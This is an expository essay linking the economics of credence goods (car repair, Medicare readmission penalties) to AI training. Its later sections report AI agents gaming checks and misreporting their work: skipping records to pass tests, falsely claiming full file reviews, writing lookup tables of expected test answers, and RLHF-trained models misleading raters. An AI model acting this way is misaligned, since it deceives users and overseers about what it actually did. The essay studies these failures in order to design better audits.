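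Bester and Ouyang (2017), in *Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good Under Limited Liability*, consider a customer who cannot collect any penalty from the expert. The customer does not know which treatment he needs and cannot observe which one he gets. Even the best contract then leads to more undertreatment than is efficient. Hiring separate experts to diagnose and treat makes the customer better off overall, but whether it makes undertreatment less likely depends on how accurate the expert's information is.

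The calculation so far takes the quality of the diagnosis as given. In the model by Chen and colleagues, an expert either recognises the problem at once or needs extra effort to diagnose it. Customers can see which treatment they get, so the two treatments can have separate prices. An expert who knows the problem is major treats it properly as long as the markup on the minor treatment exceeds the markup on the major one by no more than the expected damages. At a single price, the gap between the markups equals the whole cost saving, which gives the penalty condition above for the case without false blame. If prices follow costs, the gap is smaller and lower damages are enough.

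Honest recommendations do not guarantee careful diagnosis, though. When competition keeps prices low and wrong treatment carries no damages, experts never put extra effort into diagnosis, however little it costs. In one numerical example, the extra diagnosis is worth making if it costs no more than 25. With damages of 40 for proven undertreatment and 320 for proven overtreatment, an expert who immediately recognises one problem in five makes the extra diagnosis only if it costs at most 16. For an expert who immediately recognises four in five, the limit falls to 9, because customers gain less from paying prices that would cover the effort.

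Liability can also lead experts to refuse difficult cases. If diagnosing the problem would be expensive, an expert may turn the customer away rather than risk paying damages. Chen and colleagues show that either a minimum price or a duty to treat everyone can restore the efficient outcome if regulators also set the damages correctly.

A failed repair may earn the expert money. In *Doing Less for More*, Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) model customers who return to the same expert after a failed treatment because that is easier than finding another. An opportunistic expert can sell a cheap treatment first, since customers accept it readily, and then the expensive one when the problem persists. In the penalty condition, the profit from the second sale offsets part of the penalty *F*. If each penalized failure also brings the garage a new sale worth 2 in profit, the penalty in the first example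 has to rise from 10 to 12.

Xu and colleagues also find that better diagnosis can increase this kind of undertreatment. This is consistent with the benefits of diagnostic effort in the model by Chen and colleagues, where liability gives experts a reason to learn what the customer needs and act on it. In the model by Xu and colleagues, an expert who faces no liability and hopes for a second sale can use the same knowledge to identify customers whom a cheap treatment will bring back.

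### Fines for hospital readmissions

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, runs a large test of delayed penalties. Since October 2012, its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has fined hospitals when too many patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and now covers six conditions and procedures. The fines total about $500 million a year, according to *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, a summary of the research from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

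The programme does not ask whether the hospital caused any particular readmission. It compares each hospital's total with the number expected for patients like its own. The formula, which Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, sets out in an online appendix, can be written as

penalty rate = (1/*B*) × sum over conditions of max(0, *r* − 1) × *b*,

where *r* is the ratio of actual to expected readmissions for a condition, *b* is the hospital's revenue from that condition and *B* is its total revenue, both counting Medicare patients only. A hospital at or below the expected number for every condition pays nothing.

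A single readmission can therefore be expensive. Suppose a hospital treats 100 heart failure patients at $10,000 each, and 20 are expected to return. If 21 do, the hospital is 5% over the expected number and owes 5% of the $1 million in payments, or $50,000. Penn LDI similarly estimates that one extra readmission costs a hospital five to six times the payment for a typical stay. The fine has to exceed the income from readmissions because Medicare pays for the second stay as well as the first.

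Medicare's readmission fine comes late because each year's penalty rate is based on a three-year period that ended two years earlier, so a readmission affects payments between two and four years afterwards. Medicare also caps the fine at 3% of its payments to a hospital. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, put Medicare's share of hospital revenue at about 35% and hospital profit margins at about 4%. The maximum fine is therefore about 1% of revenue, or a quarter of a typical margin.

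The greater weakness may be the link between readmissions and poor care. Ziedan and Kaestner cite an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that only 11% of readmissions are potentially preventable, or about two of the 20 expected in the example. A hospital with more readmissions than expected would save $100,000 in fines by preventing both, but lose about $20,000 in payments for those stays. However, it cannot reliably identify those two patients in advance. If it has to give all 100 patients extra care, it gains only if the care works and costs less than $800 per patient. In one review that Ziedan and Kaestner quote, such measures significantly reduced readmissions in just five of 16 randomised trials.

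A longer window for counting readmissions adds to the false blame on hospitals. About two-thirds of readmissions within 30 days happen after the first week, when they depend more on the patient's behaviour and on care outside the hospital. A seven-day window would miss most of these readmissions, but those it counted would better reflect the hospital's care.

Comparing each hospital with an expected number should remove much of this false blame, because the formula allows for the readmissions that even the best hospital has. The comparison is only as good as its adjustment for how sick the patients are, which explains little of the variation for some conditions. Medicare fined 53% of hospitals in every one of the programme's first five years, and Ziedan and Kaestner estimate that only about 20% of hospitals face much uncertainty about whether they will be fined. They attribute this mainly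 to differences between patients that the adjustment leaves out. A hospital that expects a fine whatever it does has less reason to improve, although its fine still grows with each additional readmission until it reaches the cap.

#### The effect on readmissions

The readmission rate for the three original conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, according to an early study summarised in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Does It Do Any Good* (2019). The declines were largest at the hospitals and for the conditions subject to fines.

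Part of that decline reflects changes in record-keeping. Around the time the programme began, new standards for electronic claims let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. Patients then looked sicker on paper, so their expected readmissions went up and the adjusted rate fell even where just as many patients came back. Accounting for the new standards removes 48% of the decline in adjusted readmission rates for the targeted conditions. After a further correction for different starting rates, the remaining decline is statistically indistinguishable from the decline in two comparison groups that the programme did not target. Either the fines had no effect, or they reduced readmissions across the whole hospital system by about half as much as first estimated.

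Chance can also make a penalty look effective. Some hospitals have high readmission rates in the years used to set the fine because of bad luck, and their rates fall afterwards even if they change nothing. Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, studied 2,823 hospitals from 2016 to 2019. Excess readmissions fell most where the incentive to avoid them was greatest, and rose at hospitals with no incentive. An effective penalty would produce this pattern, but hospitals returning to their usual rates after lucky or unlucky years would produce a similar one.

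Gupta (2021), in the published version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, tries to separate the two. He predicts each hospital's risk of a fine from its quality and patients in 2006 and 2007, before the law that created the programme, so that a run of bad luck just before the first fines cannot produce the result. He finds that hospitals' responses to the penalty account for two-thirds of the observed fall in readmissions. An earlier draft of the paper estimated the programme's effect as a 5% decrease.

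Ziedan and Kaestner reach the opposite conclusion. They find little effect using a regression-kink design, which looks for a change in the trend of outcomes at the point where the fine begins to rise. They also note that readmissions fell for conditions that the programme did not target. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a hospital just below the threshold has almost as much reason to worry about next year's fine as one just above it. If both improved, a comparison at the threshold would show little difference. Gupta's method can detect that kind of anticipation, but it depends on the assumption that hospitals at high and low risk of a fine would otherwise have followed similar trends. Most of this evidence is consistent with a modest reduction in readmissions but not a large one.

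Even a real fall in readmissions may not reflect better treatment. Gupta attributes about half of the effect he measures to better quality. The other mechanism he examines is a change in which patients hospitals admit. If a patient returns to the emergency department and doctors send him home instead of admitting him, the hospital avoids a readmission without having treated him any better the first time. In the penalty condition, this lowers *q*₁, the chance that a poor outcome counts against the hospital, without changing the outcome.

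#### The dispute over deaths

If hospitals turned away patients who needed a bed, some of those patients might have died. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared death rates in four periods spanning the programme's announcement and start. According to Penn LDI's summary, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia. Among heart attack patients, they fell after the announcement and did not change when the fines began.

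The result depends partly on which deaths the study counts. Wadhera and colleagues' main measure includes only patients who left hospital alive. If hospitals save more of their sickest patients, more frail people go home and some die there, so deaths after discharge can rise while total deaths fall. When the researchers counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant change for heart failure or pneumonia.

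Gupta compares hospitals by their risk of a fine and finds more favourable results. In his pre-publication estimates, 30-day heart attack mortality fell by about 0.45 percentage points and one-year mortality by about 1.3 points, with no meaningful effect for the other two conditions. The 30-day fall was significant only at the 10% level.

Timing also counts against the claim that the fines caused deaths. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, which covers 2006 to 2014, confirms that deaths after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia. But they were already rising before Medicare announced the programme, and the trend did not change at the announcement or when Medicare began collecting the fines.

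## What is undertreatment by an AI model, and why might training reward it?

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI coding assistant to fix a nightly sales report program that crashes whenever it can't read a record's date. The assistant can repair the code that reads the dates, or it can make the program skip any record that causes an error. Both changes pass if the only test is whether the report finishes, but skipping records leaves sales out of the report, and the owner may not notice for months.

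Undertreatment by an AI model is output that passes a visible check but doesn't meet the user's real need. The real need is what the user wanted the work to achieve, which may differ from what the instructions or tests state. A visible check is a test or rating that is available when the model delivers the output and whose criteria the model can see or predict.

### From the garage to training

The parts of the repair market correspond to parts of training roughly as follows:

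| Car repair | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| Driver | User with a request |
| Mechanic | Model |
| Diagnosis | Working out what the request requires |
| Minor problem | Task that a shallow output solves |
| Major problem | Task that only a full output solves |
| Adding oil | Shallow output, which does enough to pass the visible check |
| Fitting an engine | Full output, which meets the real need |
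| Price | Reward for passing the visible check |
| Extra cost of the engine | Reward lost by producing the full output |
| Penalty | Reward deducted when a further check finds a failure |

A grader that checks only whether the sales report finishes gives both repairs the same reward. The model is then like a mechanic with neither liability nor verifiability, who can bill for an engine whether or not he fits one. The problem grows when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a file editor. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, point out that training often gives such a run a single score at the end. A high score then reinforces every step, including any on which the agent cut corners.

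A driver who pays for a repair also suffers if it fails. In training, the grader gives the reward but isn't affected if the fix fails, and the shop owner with the missing sales may not exist, because the prompt may come from a collection of practice tasks. The grader is more like an insurer who pays the garage after looking at a photograph of the car.

Agents usually finish with a report on what they did, which serves the same purpose as a mechanic's bill. An assistant that skips the bad records and reports "date problem fixed" is like a mechanic who adds oil and bills for an engine. If the assistant instead reports that it skipped 40 records and did not repair the dates, the repair is just as incomplete, but the owner can ask for the rest.

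### What a full output costs

For a model, the equivalent of an expert's parts and labor costs is anything that lowers the expected reward of the full output compared with the shallow one.

Length is the easiest drawback to measure, because some graders deduct points for it. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the models' abilities and risks, OpenAI adjusts scores on a set of medical questions for the length of the answers. On one test, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,740 characters, and the adjustment raised its score from 95.3 to 95.5. Another model's answers averaged 4,171 characters, and its score fell from 95.8 to 95.0. The adjustment therefore turned the longer answers' half-point lead into a half-point deficit. These are test scores, but a training reward with the same adjustment would favour the shorter answers.

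Even a small deduction for length can discourage proper repairs. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the sales report and all pass, but the two that repair the dates properly each lose 0.05 for extra length. The average score is 0.9875. The six shallow attempts are 0.0125 above it and the two proper repairs are 0.0375 below it, so the update makes proper repairs less likely. Some versions of the update also divide these differences by the spread of the scores, in which case a deduction of 0.005 would have the same effect here as one of 0.05.

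Time limits work in a similar way. If a run must finish within a fixed number of steps to score at all, a thorough agent risks scoring nothing. Agents can keep stopping early even after the limit is lifted. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short runs stopped too soon even when they had room to continue.

The full output may also be less likely to pass the visible check. Repairing the dates means changing more code than skipping a few records, and any of those changes could break something that the test covers. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders, whether people or other models, may also rate an agent's report lower if it discloses a gap than if it presents the work as complete. An agent that mentions the 40 skipped records would then receive a lower reward than one that doesn't mention them.

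### The penalty condition for rewards

For the mechanic to be honest, the extra penalty he could expect from undertreating had to be at least as large as the cost he saved. The same condition can be written in terms of rewards. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the economic literature.

Suppose an output earns 1 if it passes the visible check. The shallow output passes 90% of the time and the full one 80%, and the full one costs 0.05 more in length. The shallow output's advantage is

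0.90 − (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.15.

Now suppose developers audit 10% of all outputs more thoroughly. An audit detects 60% of shallow outputs and wrongly flags 5% of full ones. The chance of a penalty is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for a shallow output (*q*₁) and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for a full one (*q*₀). Training favours the full output on average only if

(0.06 − 0.005) × *F* ≥ 0.15,

so the penalty *F* must be at least about 2.7, or almost three times the reward for passing. Changing one number at a time gives:

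| Change to the example | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Developers audit half of all outputs | 0.5 |
| Audits detect only 30% of shallow outputs | 6.0 |
| Audits wrongly flag 30% of full outputs | 5.0 |
| The full output passes only 60% of the time | 6.4 |
| Both outputs pass equally often | 0.9 |

Making the visible check easier for good work to pass can therefore help as much as improving the audit. If the two outputs passed the check equally often, only the disadvantage from length would remain, and the penalty could fall by two-thirds.

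A developer may not want a penalty larger than the reward for passing. If the audit covers only outputs that passed, and can at most take back the point given for passing, the developer would have to audit 30% of those outputs to remove the shallow output's advantage. The same problem arises with a garage that has little to lose.

The figure of 2.7 also assumes that every task of this kind needs the full output. If only half do, and the model cannot tell which, a shallow output is a fault only half the time, so the penalty has to be about 5.5 before training favours the full output for every task.

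### Where the comparison fails

Drivers in the standard model foresee undertreatment, so they pay less or stay at home. In training, nobody posts prices, and a grader keeps giving the full reward for shallow outputs until a developer notices and changes the grader.

The mechanic can also read a new law and start fitting engines the next day, before he incurs any penalty. In training, a penalty generally changes a model's behaviour only after the model has produced a shallow output and an audit has caught it. Training can also reinforce a full output only if the model sometimes produces one. If all eight attempts at the sales report skip the bad records, there is no proper repair for the update to make more likely.

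A behaviour shaped by training can appear even where it earns no reward. A mechanic would have no reason to add oil if doing so saved no money, but a model might produce a shallow output simply because similar outputs scored well on other tasks.

The largest difference is that the standard economic model assumes the expert can diagnose the problem and fix it, whereas a language model may misread the request, or understand it but be unable to do the work. Economists would not call either failure undertreatment, though the user may receive exactly the same output as from undertreatment.

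### Language models in the mechanic's place

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, play the experts in experiments with nearly the same payoffs and costs as Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory game. In each market, four experts competed for four customers. Either the same model or people played the customers.

When Erlei told the model to maximise its own payoff, without liability or verifiability, it gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Model customers predicted this, and none visited an expert. When the prompt instead told the model to maximise the two sides' total payoff, its treatments were honest, but customers could not see the objective and still stayed away.

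Human customers were more trusting. Without either rule, 44% to 50% of them visited a model expert, depending on what data Erlei had given the model. In a parallel experiment, 66% visited a human expert. Markets with model experts achieved 37% to 38% of the possible income, compared with 61% for markets with human experts. Under liability, 77% to 78% of customers visited an expert of either kind, and both kinds of market achieved 83% to 84% of the possible income.

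Liability in these experiments prohibits undertreatment, as it does in the standard model, so no model could undertreat and escape detection. Like the earlier laboratory results, these results don't show how good an audit or how large a penalty would have to be to deter undertreatment.

Training on rewards did not create the motive either, since Erlei wrote it into the prompt. The experiments show that a model can find the mechanic's most profitable strategy when somebody explains the game. In one condition, though, the model gave every customer the cheap treatment even though it could gain nothing by undertreating. In that condition, treatments were verifiable and the model had data from earlier human markets. It charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, a markup of 2 on each.

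### Telling undertreatment from other failures

Evaluators can find out why a model missed the real need by repeating the task with the hidden criterion in the prompt. The shop owner's request, for example, would include the sentence "every sale must appear in the report". If the model still fails, it probably lacks the skill.

If a model fails a task but succeeds once a sentence is added saying what the owner needs, it had the skill, but the cause of the first failure is still unclear. The model may have misread the original request, or it may have understood the request and done the least that would pass. The added sentence would improve the result in either case, because it clarifies what the owner needs and also hints at what a grader will check.

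A second test can help separate these cases. The developer gives the original request to a fresh copy of the model and asks only for a list of what a good repair must achieve, much as a car owner might ask a mechanic who will not be doing the repair.

| With the criterion in the prompt | When asked only for a diagnosis | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Still fails | Either result | Lack of skill |
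| Succeeds | Does not mention missing sales | Misread need |
| Succeeds | Mentions missing sales | Undertreatment |

Asking for a list can weaken the diagnosis test, because it may draw attention to a requirement the model would have missed while working. A single case therefore proves little, and the comparison needs many tasks.

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that the script had only assigned the known answer. The reasoning does not always contain such evidence. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning more often included plans to disclose the problem or considered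 ways around it, and the misleading claim appeared only in the final answer.

### Raters misled after training

The clearest evidence that training can reward shallow outputs comes from an experiment on two small, older models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the human-preference training described earlier. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs.

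The programming reward is an example of a visible check that leaves out most of the real need. Problems had an average of 34 unit tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Wen and colleagues found in a pilot study that people checking such programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. To imitate these checkers, they gave a training reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests, so a program that failed all the others received the same reward as a correct one.

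After training, people judged the outputs without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. They earned more for correct judgements.

Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but their correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and one from general preferences between chatbots. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points respectively, again with little change in correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second.

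After training, the model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. Its answers to questions about passages included selective or invented evidence. People were satisfied with more of the outputs, although no more of them were correct.

The experiment does not show that the models could have done better. They had only about seven billion parameters each and may have lacked the skill to solve more of the problems. In that case, they could raise their reward only by making the output look better. An expert who can only add oil is not undertreating in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's sense, but training that rewards him for hiding that limit would be just as harmful to a more capable expert.

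### False claims of completion

Lack of skill is a much weaker explanation in some recent tests of agents. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five jobs that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model could handle the text of all the files at once, and the researchers asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. An agent received credit for a file if it saw a single line found only in that file.

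In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of cases, did not disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. For every model, more than half of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, and more capable models did no better.

An agent that opened some of the files could have opened the rest. If it claims to have read them all, it usually understood that the user wanted them all read. The remaining explanations are undertreatment and a mistake about what it had already done.

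The researchers had planted defects in the files, which makes it possible to distinguish undertreatment from overcharging. An agent that skipped a file but still found every defect was only overcharging if it claimed a full review. But agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

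These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files larger and more scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to all agent work.

In ordinary use the problem is less frequent but still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the records of the work. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, where the user had objected and the agent had conceded the point, 69% overstated the success of the task. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with each case.

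Some of those claims look more like poor diagnosis than undertreatment. In one example, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every command that began with a comment, and every command did. The agent had attempted the full repair but had not checked whether it worked.

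If carelessness alone explained false reports, some of them should understate what the agent achieved. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, found little sign of this. The records contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. In one of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did understate a result. It reported that two test tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four declines it had recorded for the version it delivered. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, and an agent that never runs its finished code will tend to err on the optimistic side even without a reward for doing so. However, skipping that last run also saves effort, and a grader may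 not notice.

#### How training could produce them

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that graders cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing claim that it was done, so training rewards the claim. This is the mechanic's situation. The problem should be worst on long or tedious tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

In the second case, training never rewards a false claim. If the practice tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports, training rewards both doing the work and reporting it as done, and the results cannot show which of the two the model has learned. The difference appears only later, on a task where the work takes a lot of effort. Auditing the practice tasks would not help, since the audits would find nothing wrong.

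Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, but they report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This supports the first explanation. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This suggests that learning to admit that a task is impossible may not carry over to admitting that a possible task is unfinished. The training may still have helped, since nobody has compared those models with versions trained without it.

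OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to real ChatGPT conversations and predicted that it would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. These simulations were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is about as large as the predicted improvement, although some of that error should cancel out when comparing two simulated models.

### Research papers that failed openly

An agent's poor work can also have little to do with a misleading output. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

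The agents knew the standard they had to meet, because they had a conference review form and could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They failed despite knowing the standard, which under the first test above suggests that they lacked skill or judgement.

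The papers also don't count as undertreatment, because they did not pass the check at hand. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents said so when they submitted their work. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, by which they mean hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence went against. Five times, a subagent (a helper model working on part of the task) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

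Other details look more like cutting corners. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared the project complete with hours remaining, even though its reviewer had just rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of time and resources, but training that rewarded finishing early could produce the same behavior.

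Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit. Neither lack of skill nor a hidden criterion explains this well, because the agents had explicit instructions about length and shortening a paper is far easier than the engineering they had completed without help. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents lost track of instructions as the days passed, so even a requirement stated at the start may need repeating before a failure to meet it counts as evidence of undertreatment.

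## Can held-out tests stand in for liability?

Developers can grade an AI model's work with a held-out test, which the model does not see while it works, much as a driver who suspects that a mechanic did only enough to start the engine can take the car to an inspector whose checklist the mechanic has never seen. The model cannot tailor its output to cases it does not know, so shallow work should fail more often than full work. This raises *q*₁, the chance of a penalty for shallow work, in the penalty condition, but it does not rule such work out, whereas liability does in the standard model.

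### Grading code with hidden tests

SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, relies on held-out tests. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature, that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The patch must pass all of them. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand.

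Developers also use hidden tests of this kind in training. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how they collect issues and fixes from public projects, have the model work on the code from before each fix, and base its reward on the hidden test results.

In an evaluation, by contrast, developers run the tests only to measure the model. A bad result does not change the model's parameters, so it does not discourage undertreatment until someone acts on it.

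Some designs also give the model visible tests, which it can run any number of times. The difference between the visible and held-out pass rates then indicates how much the visible result overstates the program's quality.

### The chance of catching a shallow program

Suppose that the shop owner's sales report has to handle 20 kinds of record, and a shallow program silently drops two of them. A tester picks five kinds at random and checks that they appear in the report. The shallow program passes if both of the kinds it drops are among the 15 that the tester left out, and the chance of that is

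15/20 × 14/19 = 0.55.

The test therefore catches the program about 45% of the time. Testing more kinds raises the chance, but only if the tester knows that the troublesome kinds exist:

| Kinds tested | Tester knows of both dropped kinds | Tester knows of only one | Tester knows of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 26% | 0% |
| 10 | 76% | 53% | 0% |
| 15 | 95% | 79% | 0% |
| 18 | 99% | 95% | 0% |

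A tester who doesn't know about either kind can test all 18 other kinds and still pass the program. This may be common, because the tester and the model often start from the same request. If the owner complains about a crash but doesn't mention refunds entered without a date, the program and the tests may both leave them out.

Even a 45% chance of detection can be enough to make training favour the full output over the shallow one. In the earlier example, the shallow output passed the visible check 90% of the time and the full one 80%, and the full one lost 0.05 for its extra length. Suppose an output now earns its point only if it also passes the five held-out cases. The shallow output's expected reward falls to 0.90 × 0.55, or about 0.50, while the full output still earns 0.75. An audit of 10% of outputs needed a penalty of 2.7 to achieve this. Held-out tests need no extra penalty because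 a computer can run them on every output. But if the tester doesn't know about either of the dropped kinds, the shallow output still earns 0.90 and training favours it as before.

### Gaps between visible and held-out results

Models that can see the tests sometimes satisfy the tests instead of the request. To measure this, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 shorter, competition-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench so that any program that passed had to violate the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions where the two disagreed.

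GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong value, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems altered in the same way. When the prompt told GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests, its pass rate on LiveCodeBench problems with two contradictory tests fell from 92% to 1%.

Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, partly because a model can hardly match a wrong value it has never seen. However, agents without access to the tests also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, they recovered their legitimate performance, but they could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

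*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and held-out test results on 30 larger jobs, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature alone, while the held-out tests combined features as a real user would. The written specification required those combinations to work. For a database, the visible tests checked separately whether a query could join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a held-out test checked whether one query could do all three.

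Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests. The gap tended to be wider on larger jobs. At the 90th percentile (the worst tenth of runs), it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

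In the most extreme case, an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. This table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run kept the table because it chose between versions by their scores on the visible tests.

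Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and held-out results as reward hacking, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of it.

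One experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate undertreatment from lack of skill. They added tests of combined features to the visible set, which is like stating the hidden criterion in the prompt. On the database job, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do most of the missing work once the visible score depended on it. On the compiler job, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, so lack of skill is the more likely explanation for those jobs.

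#### Held-out tests against model graders

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared held-out tests with model graders that judged whether each program was a genuine solution to one of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. They gave three commercial coding agents tests that the agents could read and edit, and held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents.

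On the 145 problems with clear requirements, OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its program once, Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never. However, Claude Code, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, produced what the researchers call heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the problems. These programs handle many cases without solving the general problem, for instance by answering 0 whenever the input is large. They are closer to undertreatment than programs with the answers written in, although an agent that could not find a full solution might also write one.

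Most of the heuristic programs failed the visible tests. Six passed, but three of those failed the held-out tests. The other three passed both because the held-out cases were too similar to the visible ones to expose the shortcut.

Nine programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Three were the heuristic programs, two contained stored answers, and four were legitimate attempts that failed a single held-out case. Gabor and colleagues count those four as false alarms because they wanted to detect cheating. But if the tests are meant to replace liability, catching those four failures counts in the tests' favour, because the user's program fails whatever the agent's motive.

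As a grader, GPT-5 missed no confirmed case on the clearly specified problems and raised one false alarm. But people mainly reviewed programs that at least one automated method had flagged, so a case that no method flagged would usually not count as a miss.

Model graders detected less of the cheating on larger tasks. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, they detected 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where a patch may affect many files. In one case, the agent had kept an outdated setting in use, contrary to the instructions, and the grader accepted its explanation that this preserved compatibility with older software. A held-out test of that setting would have given the same result whatever the agent wrote about it.

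### Patches that pass and still fall short

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined AI-written patches from three tools. All of the patches had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, an average of 7.8% of these patches failed.

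They then had a language model write new tests to find differences between each accepted patch and the developers' own fix. The tests found differences in 29.6% of the patches. Many were harmless, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Combining the two kinds of error, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches were incorrect.

One of the wrong patches closely resembles the sales report that skips bad records. A geometry program was rejecting valid points because, under one setting, it wrongly treated ordinary coordinates as imaginary numbers. The developers corrected the faulty check. The AI tool's patch turned the check off under that setting, which stopped the false rejections but let the program accept points with imaginary coordinates.

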